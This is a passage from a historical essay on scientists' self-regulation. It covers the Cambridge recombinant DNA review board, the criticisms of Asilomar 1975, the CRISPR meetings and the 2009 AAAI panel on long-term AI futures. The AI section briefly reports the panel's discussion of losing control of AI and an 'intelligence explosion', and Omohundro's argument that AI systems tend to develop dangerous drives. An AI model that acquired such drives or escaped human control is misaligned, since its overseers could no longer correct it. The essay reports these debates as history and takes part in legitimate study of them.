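After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, reports that the halt covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 containment and relied on the universities' good faith, though some later accounts describe a ban on all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended the halt by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

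### Nine residents

In the letter announcing the board (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected two other designs. He decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He decided against a panel of scientists because disagreement among scientists was the only reason the council was considering the matter, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not taken a position. He instead contacted residents "from different walks of life" and asked them to serve.

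Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, lists them:

- Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as vice-chairman
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood committee
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to a hospital's board
- Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University
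- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- John Brusch, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker

Other accounts give the number of members as seven or eight, perhaps because they leave out the chairman, who was a city official. None of the nine did research in molecular biology. They were not very representative of the city, since several worked in health care and two had sat on the council. They were not all neutral either. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People. Sullivan controlled this list as much as Berg controlled his in 1975, whereas organisers of recent citizens' panels on AI have often chosen members by lot.

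Sullivan also set the question, which was whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge. The members could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. They began with the NIH guidelines and a lot of material from both sides, then heard supporters and opponents argue their cases, much as a jury would. Sullivan had given them two months, but they met twice a week for about four, whereas the scientists at Asilomar had three and a half days.

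They reported on 21 December 1976 and unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. In passages that Scheffler quotes, they wrote that decisions about its risks and benefits should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They also thought that not being scientists had helped them, because they had never worried about the universities losing money or staff. That probably made it easier to concentrate on safety, though a city deciding whether to ban research might reasonably want to consider those losses.

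Like the scientists before them, the residents did not take up the alteration of human genes. They called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". Adding lay people had not widened the discussion, because Sullivan had asked them a narrow question.

### The council's law

On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban on the research and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that he nevertheless filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Ackermann thought the city could not stop the research. If scientists could not do it in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb.

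The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city and added to them:

| Question | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, February 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Researchers with NIH money | Anyone doing such experiments in the city |
| What is the penalty? | Possible loss of funding | $200 a day, and the city may close the laboratory |
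| Is P4 work allowed? | Yes, in a P4 laboratory | No |
| How weak must bacteria be at P3? | It depends on the experiment | At least EK2, a grade the NIH had to certify |
| Who sits on each institution's safety committee? | Mainly a matter for the institution | Several disciplines, technicians and a community member whom the city approves |
| Must laboratories check workers for escaped bacteria? | No equivalent rule | Yes, as far as the technology allows |
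| Who decides on looser rules? | The NIH | A new city committee has to approve them too |

The city's rules applied to everyone, including people doing privately funded work, which the federal rules did not cover. The rules on committees and health checks would mainly help technicians, who had no vote at Asilomar and were among the people most likely to swallow or inhale lab material.

Time called the Cambridge rules "only slightly more strict" than the federal ones. That was true for most experiments, but some researchers wanted to do experiments that the city restricted much more heavily. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city had forbidden work the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's P3 laboratory was not finished, so Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or work farther away. Thomas Maniatis moved his work to Cold Spring Harbor in New York.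 Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, admitted that many biologists felt handicapped, but he was not very sympathetic. He thought that if suitable bacteria did not exist yet, scientists now had a reason to develop them.

### The bills in Congress

Other cities and states considered their own rules. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but the governor vetoed it after biologists, including Norton Zinder, lobbied him hard. Scientists feared having to follow different rules in every town.

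A federal law could have prevented that, but Kennedy's bill alarmed many of them even more. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. The bill would have applied to companies as well as universities. Berg now spent much of his time on the political argument. In a 1977 letter quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

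Kennedy postponed action on the bill in September 1977, and the legislation eventually died in a House committee. In Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, science journalist Victor McElheny attributes this partly to personal animosity between the committee's chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee working on it. If he is right, the bill's failure should not be read as a considered judgement by Congress that scientists could regulate themselves. Private companies remained outside federal control.

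### A wider committee and looser rules

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules, continued to oversee the research. Its first members were mostly scientists, and Fredrickson turned to a separate advisory group for other views. In late 1978, after prodding from the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, he enlarged the committee and added members concerned with the social side of the research. The enlarged committee began work in 1979, and a former congressman, Ray Thornton, later chaired it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that people came to see the committee as broadly representative of public opinion.

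By then the main argument was about how quickly to relax the rules. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so anyone who proposed a change could seem to be breaking a promise. Walters thinks this oversight did more harm than the guidelines' initial strictness. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) describes an overflow crowd at an NIH meeting that December on whether to loosen the guidelines. Even Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining by early 1979 that the NIH was moving too slowly.

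Meanwhile, laboratories kept doing the experiments and the feared dangers did not appear. At first this could have meant that containment was working, but as the NIH loosened the rules and still no danger appeared, it became more likely that the hazard had been small all along. In 1980 and 1981 some organisers of the 1975 meeting backed proposals to abolish the committee and make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and Thornton kept the committee but relaxed the rules further, and by about 1982 the NIH had left what little oversight remained to local institutions. The members from outside science did not stop the rules from being relaxed, but they kept the committee from going as far as some of the scientists wanted.

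### Good judgement or wasted years

Some people take the Cambridge board as proof that lay people can judge technical risks. The best evidence for this view is that experts on opposite sides respected the board's work. The Harvard Crimson reported praise from Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, and from George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed it. Wald said the members had educated themselves very well and had "exercised sober judgement".

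But the board started from guidelines that scientists had spent more than a year writing, and it mostly accepted them. Checking a technical document for gaps takes skill, but it is easier than estimating an unknown risk, which the scientists at Asilomar had not managed either. The board never predicted that the hazard would be small, so the hazard's small size does not show that the board was right. The board did show that nine people who did no research in the field, two of them doctors, could understand the dispute well enough to choose a cautious and workable policy.

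Others regard the whole affair as a waste of time. James Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and said scientists should be ashamed of it. Fredrickson complains in his memoir that the rules restricted the experiments that could have measured the risk. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the federal committee set the research back by two or three years at most. He had helped to run the system he was judging, so the true figure may be higher, but little of the delay can have come from Cambridge, where the halt lasted about six months and affected some experiments at two universities. The scientists' own federal guidelines, and the lack of a way to revise them, probably caused more delay than the residents did. In 1976, nobody had the evidence that later made the precautions look excessive.

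### When Biogen came to town

The Cambridge rules were tested again in 1980, when Biogen, a Swiss-based company, wanted to open a laboratory in East Cambridge. By then, the city's oversight committee had lost too many members to function, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that the council revived the review board in November 1980, this time to study commercial manufacture.

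The board found that sewage from many buildings around the site ran through wooden pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Residents are more likely than molecular biologists to know this kind of thing. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers, and in April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. Studying the subject had not reassured one former board member from East Cambridge, who told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" of a recombinant DNA factory.

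Scheffler argues that the rules helped to attract the industry, because companies wanted to know which rules would apply before spending millions of dollars on a site. Biogen's papers partly support him. An executive preferred Cambridge because "the battle [...] has been fought", while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. But the company's American advisers had insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT, and a firm that needs to be near those universities will accept a lot of regulation.

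Neighboring Somerville had no recombinant DNA rules and had never had a review board when the Genetics Institute, another new company, proposed a laboratory there. About 200 residents came to discuss it in early 1981, the city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site. A review board might have calmed residents, but the subject was also new to them because Somerville had no university laboratories doing such work.

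Cambridge was an unusually favourable place for a citizens' board. Sullivan could call on residents who included a specialist in infectious diseases and a structural engineer, nearby universities could answer questions, and the council could turn the recommendations into law within weeks. The members also gave the board far more time than most such groups get. A group of residents that the city picked in October 2026 to advise on technology in public safety was due to meet four times (Bustillos, 2026, *Cambridge selects broad swath of residents to advise on use of technology*). Because the hazard turned out to be small, nobody learned how well the 1976 board's safeguards would have worked against a dangerous organism.

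## How the 1975 meeting became a model and a target

People who want scientists to control a new technology often cite the 1975 meeting, and so do people who think that control should not be left to scientists. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who has studied the meeting in detail, described three competing accounts of it at its fiftieth anniversary. Clark (2025) reports them in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*: some people remember the meeting as a model of responsible self-government, others as an exercise that needlessly disrupted science, and others as an elite's attempt to avoid regulation.

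Most people in all three camps could agree that scientists wrote rules early, that the hazard turned out to be tiny, and that Congress never passed a law. They disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve and whether it was good that Congress stayed out.

### The organisers' account

Two of the organisers, Berg and Singer, made the case for the meeting on its twentieth anniversary in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995). They emphasise how the rules changed over time. Governments sometimes regulate an environmental hazard only after it has done harm, they write, and sometimes keep strict rules even after they know that the risk is minimal. With recombinant DNA, officials started with strict guidelines and loosened them as evidence came in. By 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them.

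Berg and Singer also defend the narrow agenda. They say the organisers deliberately left out the ethics of genetic engineering, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were still speculative. Commercial uses were closer than that suggests, since doctors began testing insulin from engineered bacteria on people in 1980, five years after the meeting.

Berg later wrote that the scientists' main gain was public trust, because they had pointed out the risks of their own work when they had every incentive to keep quiet. The evidence for this is mixed, since some Cambridge residents had taken the moratorium as a sign that the work was dangerous. Berg also gave a less flattering explanation of why Congress lost interest. In an interview quoted in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), he attributed it to "money," citing the founding of Genentech, the first big recombinant DNA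 company, and its first sale of shares. The share sale came in 1980, too late to have stopped the 1977 bills, but Genentech had existed since 1976. If Berg was even partly right, some legislators backed off because the technology looked valuable, whatever they thought of the scientists.

### The case that it harmed science

Berg and Singer concede the main point to those who think the precautions were unnecessary. They write that by 1995 the overwhelming view was that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were correct. Researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

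Some of the scientists who attended were bitter about it. James Watson recalled that for a couple of years he "just thought about regulations, not about science". Boyer called the meeting a nightmare. Cohen remembered "almost religious fervor" and said that people with contrary views were afraid to speak. If he was right, the lopsided vote on the last morning is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The few who voted against the statement, including Cohen, were mostly famous, and a young researcher might have found it harder to dissent.

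The focus on genetic engineering also had less obvious drawbacks. Berg and Singer complain that regulators demanded more of a crop altered with recombinant DNA than of one bred conventionally, even though the breeder is less likely to know which genes have changed. They trace this to the early debate, which scientists had started and which focused on the novelty of the technique. Baltimore told Grace that worry about engineered weapons had probably distracted people from natural germs, which he thought were still more promising as weapons.

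But the critics have the benefit of hindsight. Berg said most members of his committee had expected little or no risk, but none of them could put it at zero. Many of his colleagues now say they should have known better because microbes constantly pick up foreign DNA in nature, but biologists did not know that in 1975. To show that the precautions were foolish, a critic would have to show that the evidence available then could rule out a disaster. Grace found no strong argument that it could, and scientists still disagree about this.

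The precautions also had a benefit unrelated to recombinant DNA. The field had been attracting researchers with no training in handling microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced people. The new rules required these researchers to learn how to handle microbes properly.

### "Making public policy in private"

Most of the academic criticism belongs to the third account. Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge review board, wrote a history of the controversy in 1982, which Grace quotes at length. He thought the organisers had considered only the hazards of experiments the participants wanted to do, so the meeting could supply at most one of the inputs a policy needed. He also writes that the organisers refused to publish the plasmid group's report in full because they worried it might look like a minority report.

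Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut developed this criticism in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). They argue that scientists narrow a debate in stages. Scientists first define the problem as the risks they know best, so everyone else has to defer to them. When people then raise other concerns, scientists conclude that the public does not understand the science. The article quotes Senator Kennedy, who said the participants "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

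Their main evidence is the fight over genetically modified crops. The scientists of 1975 did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. When American regulators later approved releases with little public notice, activists had to sue to make them follow existing environmental law. Boycotts, the destruction of test fields and a World Trade Organization case followed. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy adds that people in poorer countries often saw the problem differently from the start. Her editorial in *Science*, summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), describes governments disputing crop patents or banning some of the technology, and civil society groups consulting farmers. She thinks Western scientists could have learned from this but dismissed it.

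Hurlbut (2025) returned to the subject for the fiftieth anniversary in *Taking responsibility*. He argues that the specific rules matter less than the approach to self-regulation that scientists took from the meeting. In his view, this approach may win them "public acquiescence" and protect their autonomy for a while, but in the long run it has produced "reactive distrust".

The critics have good evidence that the scientists wanted to prevent legislation. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's statement that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". In 1976 Maxine Singer wrote, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". But the scientists could have feared both an epidemic and a bad law, and rules written partly to keep Congress from legislating may still be good rules. The scientists had also asked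 the NIH to set up a committee to oversee them, so they were trying to choose their regulator rather than avoid having one.

Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to establish. The worst fights over crops came about twenty years after the meeting and had other causes, such as food scares in Europe and dislike of large seed companies. Jasanoff and her co-authors acknowledge that medical biotechnology won wider acceptance than crops did, though both came from the technique that scientists had discussed narrowly in 1975. The narrow agenda therefore cannot explain much of the difference between them. It may still have left scientists and regulators unprepared for questions that farmers would have raised immediately.

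Jasanoff and her co-authors want the public to help set the agenda and to revisit it as experience accumulates. Adding a citizens' panel would not satisfy them, because they think most such panels are one-off consultations on terms experts have already fixed and rarely reach poor or marginalized people.

### Grace's study for an AI institute

By 2015, people worried about AI were citing the meeting as proof that scientists can deal with a danger in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, asked Katja Grace to check whether this was true. She read the histories and the participants' accounts, and interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church. She also asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, why efforts to make AI safe seemed unpromising to him. She took six features of those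 efforts from the conversation and looked for each in the 1975 case.

| Why AI safety work might fail | Was it also true in 1975? |
|---|---|
| The problem is unlike earlier ones | Partly. The organisms were new, but gloves and quarantine would probably still have helped |
| Few eminent scientists are worried | No. Three of the five organisers won Nobel prizes, one of them later in 1975 |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes. It relied on speculation across several disciplines |
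| The remedies have no other use | Mostly, except that laboratories became safer in general |
| Nobody can learn by trial and error | Largely. Nobody can recall a germ that has escaped |
| Work has to start fifteen years or more ahead | No. Participants gave little time to dangers more than five years away |

Grace found a fairly good match, with two important exceptions. The 1975 warnings came from leading scientists and concerned experiments that people could already do. She wrote that AI researchers seldom led efforts to reduce AI's risks, but several of the best-known ones have since issued public warnings.

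She was more doubtful about whether the meeting had succeeded. The scientists did what they had set out to do: they kept to the moratorium, agreed on rules and saw the NIH adopt them. But they could not have averted a disaster that was never going to happen, so the question is how they would have coped with a real one. She imagines organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and better precautions that halve the chance. The precautions would halve the harm if the organisms caused stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month.

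The weakened bacteria were also less safe than people thought. Scientists usually weakened them by removing a gene they needed to make some nutrient, so that they would starve outside the laboratory. Church and colleagues later broke open ordinary *E. coli* and found that the weakened strains could live on the contents, as they presumably could in a sewer or a gut.

Grace also doubts that the participants would have shut down a large part of their field if the evidence had merely looked worrying. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people considered their own experiments safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had made the original telephone call to Berg, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

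Grace's study relies a good deal on the organisers' memories, since Berg and Baltimore were the only attendees she interviewed. She offsets this by quoting Krimsky, Boyer and Cohen, and her conclusions are less favourable than the organisers' own. She thinks the meeting plausibly averted regulation, but takes no position on whether that was good for society, which depends on whether scientists or governments should control such research.

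### Later meetings on the same pattern

When a twenty-fifth anniversary meeting was proposed as an "invitational gathering" of the original participants, historians and other guests, The Scientist's *A DNA Summit* objected that the lay public should be included too. The participants who met in 2000 doubted that anyone could repeat what the scientists had done in 1975. Russo similarly wrote at the time, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, that regulating biotechnology hadn't "gotten any easier". Berg told Grace, for example, that several conferences on embryonic stem cells had failed to reach any consensus because people who disagreed about when life begins talked past one another.

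In March 2010, about 175 specialists met at Asilomar to discuss rules for research on climate engineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The organisers later published five broad principles, including public involvement and open research, that left most practical decisions to others. The meeting produced nothing like the containment levels of 1975. The 1975 format was harder to apply to climate engineering because some experiments would have to take place outdoors, and countries could reasonably disagree about what temperature they wanted.

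The biologists who worried about the use of CRISPR to edit human embryos started with a smaller meeting. CRISPR had made it much cheaper and easier to change genes, and a child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on. Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015), by the law professor Henry Greely, describes how the meeting came about. In October 2014, Greely received an email from Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, and four colleagues. It listed thirteen invitees. Eight of them came to a one-day workshop in Napa, California, in January 2015 and signed the resulting article. Greely had "a nagging feeling" that they had agreed to keep the discussion confidential.

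Doudna circulated a draft within two weeks, and *Science* published the article online in March. Its eighteen authors included Berg, Baltimore and a few people who had not been in Napa. Greely and another lawyer were the only non-scientists. The group wanted to "strongly discourage" attempts to make babies from edited embryos while scientists and governments discussed the implications. Hurlbut (2015) notes in *Limits of Responsibility* that they called themselves "interested stakeholders".

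Greely signed the article but thought it concentrated on the wrong danger. He argued that few couples would need edited embryos, whereas cheap editing of insects, algae and livestock could change whole ecosystems. On the day *Science* published the article, it also published a method for spreading a chosen gene quickly through a whole population of animals. Greely raised the risk to ecosystems but "did not win that argument". Including a lawyer gave the scientists another view of the scope but did not change what they wrote about. Greely also thought that the people, through their governments, should make the final decision on edited babies.

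The US national academies then called a larger summit for December 2015. Finneran (2019), in *Governance and the Human Genome*, defends it as a big improvement because it had speakers from many disciplines and countries, was open to the public and was webcast. The public access answers the complaint about secrecy, though webcast viewers have no say in the agenda.

### The births of 2018

In 2015 Greely wrote that anyone who tried to make an edited baby without about ten years of safety research would have to be "criminally reckless, or insane", and that legal liability ought to deter people who had no scruples. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years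 in prison for practising medicine illegally.

The Napa article and the summit did not stop He Jiankui. According to Chinese investigators, he raised his own money and evaded supervision, so no funder had a grant to withdraw. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, but none made what they knew public. In 1974, by contrast, researchers could see fairly easily whether their colleagues were keeping to the moratorium, and they expected a meeting within months to settle what came next. The Napa group asked for restraint while discussion continued, but did not say who would end the discussion.

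The norm may still have deterred other researchers, though nobody can count those who considered such an experiment and decided against it. The speed of the condemnation suggests that most scientists did think it was wrong. But when one determined person can cause the harm, it is not enough for nearly everyone to comply. The state punished He only after the children had been born.

### A checklist from 1975

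Organisers and critics give many of the same reasons why scientists could agree on rules in 1975 and make them stick. As a checklist for a later convenor, they would be:

- Only a few laboratories can do the work.
- Public money pays for most of it.
- Researchers can contain the hazard.
- A funder is ready to enforce the rules.
- The dispute is about science and not about values.
- Company scientists do not yet dominate the field.

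A small field helps because people who know one another can reach an agreement and notice when somebody breaks it. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this work in 1975, which made it possible to keep things more or less under control. But the field was small mainly because the technique was new. Berg said that within about a year of his first experiments, joining DNA had become easy enough for a high-school class. Anyone who wants to convene a small field therefore has to act early, when there is less evidence about the risk. AI is only partly a small field, because few companies can train the strongest models but anyone can download and modify a weaker one.

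Public money mattered mostly because so much of it came from one agency. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90% of research funding at the time, and that two large private funders agreed to follow its rules. If a hundred public agencies had split the funding, none of them would have had that much influence. A single private funder might have as much influence, but would have less reason to use it against its own project.

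Containment let people who disagreed about the size of the risk agree on what to do about it. How much it protected anyone is less clear, given what Church found about the weakened bacteria. Containment also guards mainly against accidents, and does little against someone who wants to cause harm or when release is intended, as with a crop.

The moratorium held for seven months without enforcement, so peer pressure may be enough for a short halt. Permanent rules require more, including a text that a funder can use. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a condition for grants. A funder can do much less with a statement that only asks other people to act.

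Baltimore and Berg both thought that keeping to scientific questions was essential to the meeting's success. This condition is partly circular, because any convenor can meet it by taking disputed values off the agenda, as the organisers did with weapons and human engineering, and then report that everyone agreed. Excluding such questions makes agreement more likely, but the questions remain just as urgent.

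The condition about companies comes from Berg's 2008 essay in *Nature*, which Grace quotes. Berg advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the public as early as possible, because once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, agrees and thinks AI has already passed that point. Even in 1975, commercial interests were more present in the field than they appeared. Cobb thinks that if Stanford's patent application had become public before or during the meeting, the whole effort would have looked like a way of getting rich.

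Berg's experience with industry complicates his warning. He told Grace that companies had followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more faithfully than almost any university, though nobody could force them to. They had more money for secure buildings, and their neighbours would have picketed them if they had ignored the rules. But the rules already existed when most of these companies started work, and a company is more likely to follow a rule that its competitors also follow than to propose one that would delay its own product. Berg's warning is therefore plausible for voluntary agreements among researchers, but much less so for laws, since governments regularly regulate industries that are already large and profitable, including airlines and drug companies.

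## AI researchers meet among themselves, 2008 to 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of colleagues to study the long-term effects of their field. He was responding to dramatic predictions about AI, mostly from people who did not do AI research, rather than to an alarming experiment like the one Paul Berg's laboratory had planned in 1971.

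Many of the predictions went back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which smart machines design ever smarter ones. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later popularised the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake people and human history changes beyond recognition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to it, while Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found it unnerving. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz compared such ideas to the Rapture, the belief that God will carry the faithful to heaven. He felt that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement".

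AAAI gave the panel a much wider scope than Berg had allowed in 1975. Members were to consider whether and when machines might match or surpass human intelligence, whether people could lose control of them, what this would mean for jobs, law and ethics, and whether researchers needed guidelines. AAAI wanted the panel's report to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". It left open whether the anxieties were justified, but treated them as something to explain.

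### Twenty-five members

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, call the members "leading AI researchers". Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, chaired the panel with Horvitz, and the text is their interim report. AAAI lists 25 names, including both chairs. Most of these people worked in more than one area, so any grouping by field is rough:

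| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, planning and decisions | Boutilier, Cooper, Dean, Horvitz, Mackworth, McIlraith, Selman |
| Systems of several interacting programs or robots | Ishida, Kraus, Parkes, Stone, Tambe, Wellman |
| Machine learning | Dietterich, McAllester, Mitchell, Ng, Waltz |
| Robotics | Spears, Thrun, Veloso |
| Language and web search | Etzioni, Grosz |
| AI and law | Rissland |
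| Cognitive science | Boden |

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist trained in philosophy and psychology, came closest to being an outsider. Edwina Rissland studied legal reasoning, but she was a computer scientist.

Nearly all the panel's members worked at universities. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the programme entry for a conference session about the panel, lists employers for eight of them: seven universities and Microsoft. Another member, Tom Dean, worked at Google. Few members therefore had an employer's product to protect, but nearly all had built their careers on AI.

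The members discussed the questions by email and telephone for several months before they met at Asilomar. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009, a weekend, though The New York Times gives 25 February. AAAI's group photograph shows 19 of the 25 members. Only three members were based outside North America, and Boden is the only one of them in the picture.

The meeting was private. Some attendees first discussed it with other scientists in July, when the chairs and six members held a one-hour session at an AI conference in Pasadena. The public could take part in the study only by sending comments to an email address that AAAI provided.

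### Who was missing

Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noticed that nobody from machine ethics had attended the panel. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had just published a book on it. AAAI almost certainly knew about the subject, because its own magazine had published an introduction to it two years earlier. In that introduction, *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) wrote that AI researchers "must have respect for the expertise of ethicists".

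The list also included none of the best-known people making predictions about superhuman machines, such as Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy, and no one from the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI).

Selman later recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI". Many did, but some came from people with good credentials in the field. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post by Scott Alexander, lists several, including three who had published on the subject before the panel met but were not on it. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor, had argued that advanced AI systems would tend to develop dangerous drives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had discussed the power of a superintelligent machine in his doctoral thesis. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040, though he welcomed the prospect.

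Meanwhile, the people who took these ideas seriously were debating them elsewhere. In late 2008, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. In March 2009, a couple of weeks after the Asilomar weekend, AGI-09, a conference on general-purpose AI, included a workshop on the social effects of such AI. The *Conference Schedule* lists a panel on a "hard takeoff", meaning a very sudden jump in machine intelligence, and a talk on how people would earn an income if AI did all the jobs. Anyone could register for the workshop. Its speakers discussed many of the same questions as AAAI's members had at Asilomar.

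### What the subgroups concluded

Horvitz had divided the panel into three subgroups. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher, led the subgroup on the pace of AI and the loss of control. Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They thought that futurists and science-fiction writers focused on extreme outcomes and overlooked more ordinary problems.

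The subgroup nevertheless wanted more research on how to check what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. The subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". But the chairs barely explain that rationale. They come closest elsewhere in the report, where they remark that progress in AI had been steady and that many researchers found it disappointingly slow.

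Milind Tambe's subgroup was originally meant to examine the nature and timing of disruptive advances. By August its title in the interim report was "Shorter-Term Challenges", and the chairs published no forecasts of timing. The subgroup recommended work on privacy, on handing control back and forth between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to learn about people over long periods and then act against them secretly. The chairs knew of no such case, but the panel found the danger believable. Like the biologists in 1975, the chairs advised precaution, and they urged researchers to start on defences before a case appeared.

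David Waltz's subgroup, which covered ethics and law, asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm, particularly in medicine or weapons targeting. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. It concluded that these questions needed more research and that the field should engage "ethicists, psychologists, and legal scholars".

The chairs did not report any votes. They wrote of a "shared sense" on some points and of "some panelists" on others, so readers must trust their judgement of how widely each view was held. The panel also did not ask anyone to stop or change anything in particular, so a funder or regulator would have found little in the interim report to enforce. AAAI had put "guidelines" in the name of McAllester's subgroup, but the report contains none. Horvitz told The New York Times that some research might one day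 have to take place in a high-security laboratory, an idea similar to the containment of 1975, but he and Selman left it out of the report.

### The chairs' comparison with 1975

Horvitz and Selman say they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the symbolism, since the 1975 meeting there, like theirs, was about scientists' responsibility to society. They hoped to produce something as short and clear as the 1975 statement, for both scientists and the public.

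They write that "the symbolism stops there." The biologists had met in a hurry, during a moratorium, whereas the AI researchers felt no urgency and had not paused any work. Some of them thought that it was mainly non-experts who felt any urgency, because books and films about the Singularity had alarmed them.

In 1975 scientists had warned the public, but in 2009 members of the public were worried and the scientists proposed to reassure them. When The New York Times asked Berg for comment, he repeated his advice to engage the public early. McAllester's subgroup also wanted to talk to the public, but to educate people rather than ask what they thought.

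### Second thoughts

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about the time of the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, Selman recalls that in 2009 the panel saw a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". He says that over the next five years, "a good fraction" of AI researchers came to think that progress was accelerating dramatically.

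Selman's reasons are technical. Researchers had spent decades writing programs that could plan and reason but could not see or hear. Machine perception had begun to work, so those older methods could now be applied to the real world. Much of the improvement came from neural networks. Their core ideas dated from the 1980s but had needed far more data and computing power than was then available. Selman notes that researchers had not predicted this, and that many had moved away from neural networks. Large companies had also begun investing on a scale new to the field.

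Selman still did not think AI researchers could copy the biologists, who had faced an immediate risk that they could contain. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which also had ordinary uses. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems.

Horvitz instead concluded that a single study was too short. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the Stanford University project of that name directly to the AAAI panel. A standing committee with changing membership recruits a new study panel every five years, and each panel publishes a report. Horvitz chose a university partly because it also had experts in ethics, law, medicine and psychology, which somewhat remedied the narrow membership of 2009.

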